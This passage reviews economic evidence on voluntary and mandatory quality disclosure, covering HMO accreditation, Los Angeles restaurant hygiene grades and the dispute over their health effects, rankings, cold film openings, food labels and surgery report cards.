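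Jin's own explanation is competition. In the simplest version of the theory, the number of rivals makes no difference. Jin compared about 3,000 counties over eight years. In counties with more HMOs, the first application for accreditation came earlier, but a smaller share of HMOs applied. Each extra competitor made an HMO about 10% less likely to apply at any given time. Rivals tended to make the same decision in markets with few HMOs and different decisions in crowded ones.

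Rivals might act alike only because they face the same local conditions. To allow for this, Jin replaced each rival's decision with the decisions of its sister companies elsewhere in the country, and found the same pattern. She concludes that HMOs used disclosure to set themselves apart, so an HMO gained less from disclosing if its rivals already had. She warns that this is a correlation, and that HMOs that like to disclose may also prefer to enter markets with few competitors.

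Unravelling also depends on sellers always wanting to look better, and *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets* (Jung, 2010) gives a reason why this can fail for health insurers. An HMO with excellent diabetes care may not want to advertise it, because the people it attracts are likely to need expensive treatment.

HMOs gained little from disclosure. Jin and Sorensen estimated that published ratings led only 0.7% of retired federal employees to choose a different plan, because most people stay with the plan they have. If so few customers respond to good scores, a small cost or a slight risk of attracting sick members is enough to keep an HMO silent. The HMO studies rule out cost and ignorance as complete explanations for silence, but they do not show what customers inferred from it.

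### Hygiene grades and school rankings

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera pictures of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county decided to require restaurants to display a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. An A required at least 90 points out of 100, a B at least 80 and a C at least 70. Inspectors issued these cards throughout the county from January 1998, but each of its 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to adopt the display rule. In cities that had not adopted it, restaurants received the same cards but could choose whether to display them.

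Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this difference to compare compulsory and voluntary disclosure among 13,544 restaurants. After allowing for changes in how inspectors awarded points, scores rose by 4.40 points where display was compulsory and by 3.25 where it was voluntary. If unravelling were complete, the two rules should have had the same effect, and the gap between the two increases is small.

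Jin and Leslie still do not treat this as strong evidence for or against unravelling. Most cities adopted the rule within a year, so restaurants in the others may have cleaned up because they expected to have to display their cards soon. The data also show which rule applied to each restaurant, but not whether it displayed its card.

Revenue differed more between compulsory and voluntary display. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's sales did not change with its hygiene score. Under compulsory display, sales rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by about 1% for those with a C. Under voluntary display, sales rose by 3.3% for restaurants with an A, and those with a B or C did not do significantly worse.

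Jin and Leslie suggest that customers misunderstood the law. News reports emphasised that restaurants had to display their grades, without explaining that display was voluntary in many cities. A customer who thought it was mandatory everywhere might assume that a restaurant with no grade card in its window had not been inspected since the cards were introduced. He would then resemble the buyer in Dye's model, who does not know whether the seller has anything to disclose. He would be wrong about the rules but could still reason correctly from what he believed.

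Other restaurants have had the choice for longer. Bederson and co-authors (2018) studied them in *Incomplete Disclosure: Evidence of Signaling and Countersignaling*, which Jin and colleagues cite among the evidence that many restaurants post their grades only if they must. Countersignaling is when the best sellers stay silent because they can rely on their reputation, as in one equilibrium of Harbaugh and To's model. If that happens, silent restaurants include some of the cleanest as well as the dirtiest. A customer who assumes the worst of them all is then mistaken, and incomplete disclosure does not show that customers are naive.

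Universities can choose which of several rankings to publicise. Luca and Smith (2015) studied how business schools use rankings, and Jin and colleagues report that many schools publicised only those in which they did well. This is selection of the kind Milgrom described. But magazines publish the rankings themselves, so a school that leaves out a bad one hides it only from applicants who do not look it up. The assumption most in doubt is that buyers pay attention to information they could easily find. Data on what schools display do not measure how many applicants checked.

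### Evidence that isolates one assumption

Film studios usually let critics see a film before it opens. When they don't, the industry calls it a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that studios tended to open their weaker films cold, and that audiences did not fully infer that such films were worse than average.

This study comes closer than the others to testing how buyers interpret silence. A studio has seen its own film, and showing it to critics costs little, so the explanations in the first two columns of the table above fit poorly. Once the film opens, critics can review it, and researchers can compare their reviews with ticket sales to learn what the studio's silence concealed and how audiences responded to it. The test assumes that critics and audiences want roughly the same things from a film. If audiences enjoy films that critics dislike, the studio may be avoiding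 a bad review that would have misled its customers.

Other studies isolate the effect of disclosure costs. Dranove and Jin describe work by Lewis (2009) on eBay, where some sellers have professional software that makes posting photographs easier. Those sellers post far more photographs than average, and individual sellers post more after they adopt it. This change within individual sellers makes it unlikely that sellers with the software post more simply because they have better goods.

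Sometimes the certificate is unreliable. Edelman (2006) found that websites certified as trustworthy by the firm TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without its seal. TRUSTe had given out seals without much checking, so buyers would have been wrong to think badly of sites that lacked one.

Researchers can also assume a model and estimate its parameters, as Bertomeu and colleagues did with managers' earnings forecasts. They assumed that all investors interpret silence correctly. If some investors are naive, managers have more reason to stay silent, and the estimated disclosure costs will be too high.

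### Whether the law should require disclosure

Grossman concluded that if disclosure and warranties are free, the government has no reason to require them. He thought a disclosure law could even do harm, because such laws tend to be broad. American securities law, for instance, requires a company issuing shares to disclose every fact that matters to a buyer. If something later goes wrong, a buyer can sue, claiming that the company left out a warning, and search its records for evidence. Companies therefore disclose enormous amounts of information, much of it irrelevant, which buyers have to interpret. The disclosures may no longer help buyers tell good companies from bad ones.

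Grossman thought this breadth had a reason. If buyers knew which few facts mattered, they could ask for them, and unravelling would make a law unnecessary. A law is more useful when buyers do not know what to ask. A house can have so many defects that certifying the absence of each one would be expensive, and it is cheaper to make the seller reveal those she knows about.

He also noted that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and that one person's search or disclosure then affects other people. He advised readers to treat the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

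Evidence from financial markets gives some support to both halves of his argument. Dranove and Jin cite a study by Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) of a 1964 law that extended compulsory disclosure to large companies whose shares traded outside the stock exchanges. The market responded strongly, which is hard to explain if investors already knew everything that mattered. Bushee and Leuz (2005) studied a later extension to companies on the over-the-counter bulletin board, a market for small firms, and found that the expense drove the smaller ones out, so a rule that is worth its cost for a large company may not be worth it for a small one.

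Food labels raise the same issue. According to the trade magazine Progressive Grocer, changing about 250,000 labels cost the industry between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion, or roughly $5,600 to $9,200 each. That is little for a national brand but may be a lot for a product that sells in a few shops. *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies* finds that large firms were better able to respond to the regulation. If small firms had stayed silent because of the expense, Jovanovic's model implies that the law made them spend too much on disclosure. But Mathios showed that the law did change what people bought. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, point out that a compulsory label may at first affect what manufacturers produce more than what consumers choose, so sales of existing products can understate its benefits.

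#### The disputed success of hygiene grades

For years the most famous argument for compulsory disclosure was another Los Angeles result, Jin and Leslie's report that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after the hygiene cards appeared. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. Participants cited Jin and Leslie's finding in 61% of the adoption debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

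Ho and colleagues reproduced the result with the original five years of data and extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer record showed a very large salmonella outbreak in Southern California in the years before the cards, and admissions were falling from that peak when the policy began. The original study had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, where the outbreak was milder. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other Southern Californian counties, none of which had changed its grading, they found almost the same apparent effect. After they corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

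In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions had fallen relative to the rest of the state. But they agreed that the fall was not significant when they compared Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California.

This does not prove that the cards prevented no illness. A few outbreaks account for most admissions, so the numbers fluctuate widely, and Ho and colleagues note in the working-paper version that a sounder design could miss even a substantial effect. But their findings weaken the case that the kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to rule out the possibility that inspectors might have become more generous once a low score could drive customers away. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the rise in scores or the change in revenue. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (2020), another study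 of Los Angeles, argues that small details of a disclosure rule can encourage regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the businesses they oversee. *Fudging the Nudge*, which covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, also criticizes how grading works in practice.

#### When firms respond to the measure

A compulsory score also gives firms a reason to improve the score without improving the product. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart surgery, adjusted imperfectly for how ill the patients were. Hospitals could therefore improve their figures by avoiding the sickest patients, and Dranove et al. (2003) found that they did. Lu (2009) found that after the government began to publish some of the quality data it collected on American nursing homes, quality did not improve significantly on the published measures and got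 worse on the unpublished ones.

The theorem takes quality as given, so it does not cover these effects. They count against compulsory disclosure whether or not sellers would have volunteered the information. Sellers may also face the same temptation under voluntary disclosure once buyers start to rely on a score.

Mandatory disclosure had better results for drinking water in Massachusetts. Bennear and Olmstead (2007) found that large suppliers that had to mail contamination reports to their customers reduced violations by 30% to 44%, and more serious violations by 40% to 57%. Households can seldom change their water supplier, so a bad supplier that stays silent loses few sales, and unravelling is unlikely to start. The law probably worked through embarrassment or political pressure, which don't depend on competition.

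The benefit to buyers can also be small. Jin and Sorensen valued the published insurance ratings at about $160 a year to each person who changed plans because of them. Few people did, so the average over everyone was $1.11. Publishing the ratings may still be worthwhile because one report can serve millions of people, though most of them would lose little without it.

#### Making information easier to use

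These results leave room for a weaker intervention, in which the government or a website makes existing information easier to notice. *Digitizing Disclosure* studies a project with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco that put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A warning message on the pages of the worst restaurants lowered intentions to buy by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get a second. The city already had the scores, so the effect came from where and how customers saw them.

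It may be harder to teach buyers what to infer when a seller discloses nothing. In an early VoxEU summary of their experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin proposed that regulators publish how often sellers at each level of quality disclose, and reported that this had improved receivers' guesses. The 2018 version of the study found no such improvement. Feedback after every round did help, but few regulators could afford to test a product after every purchase.
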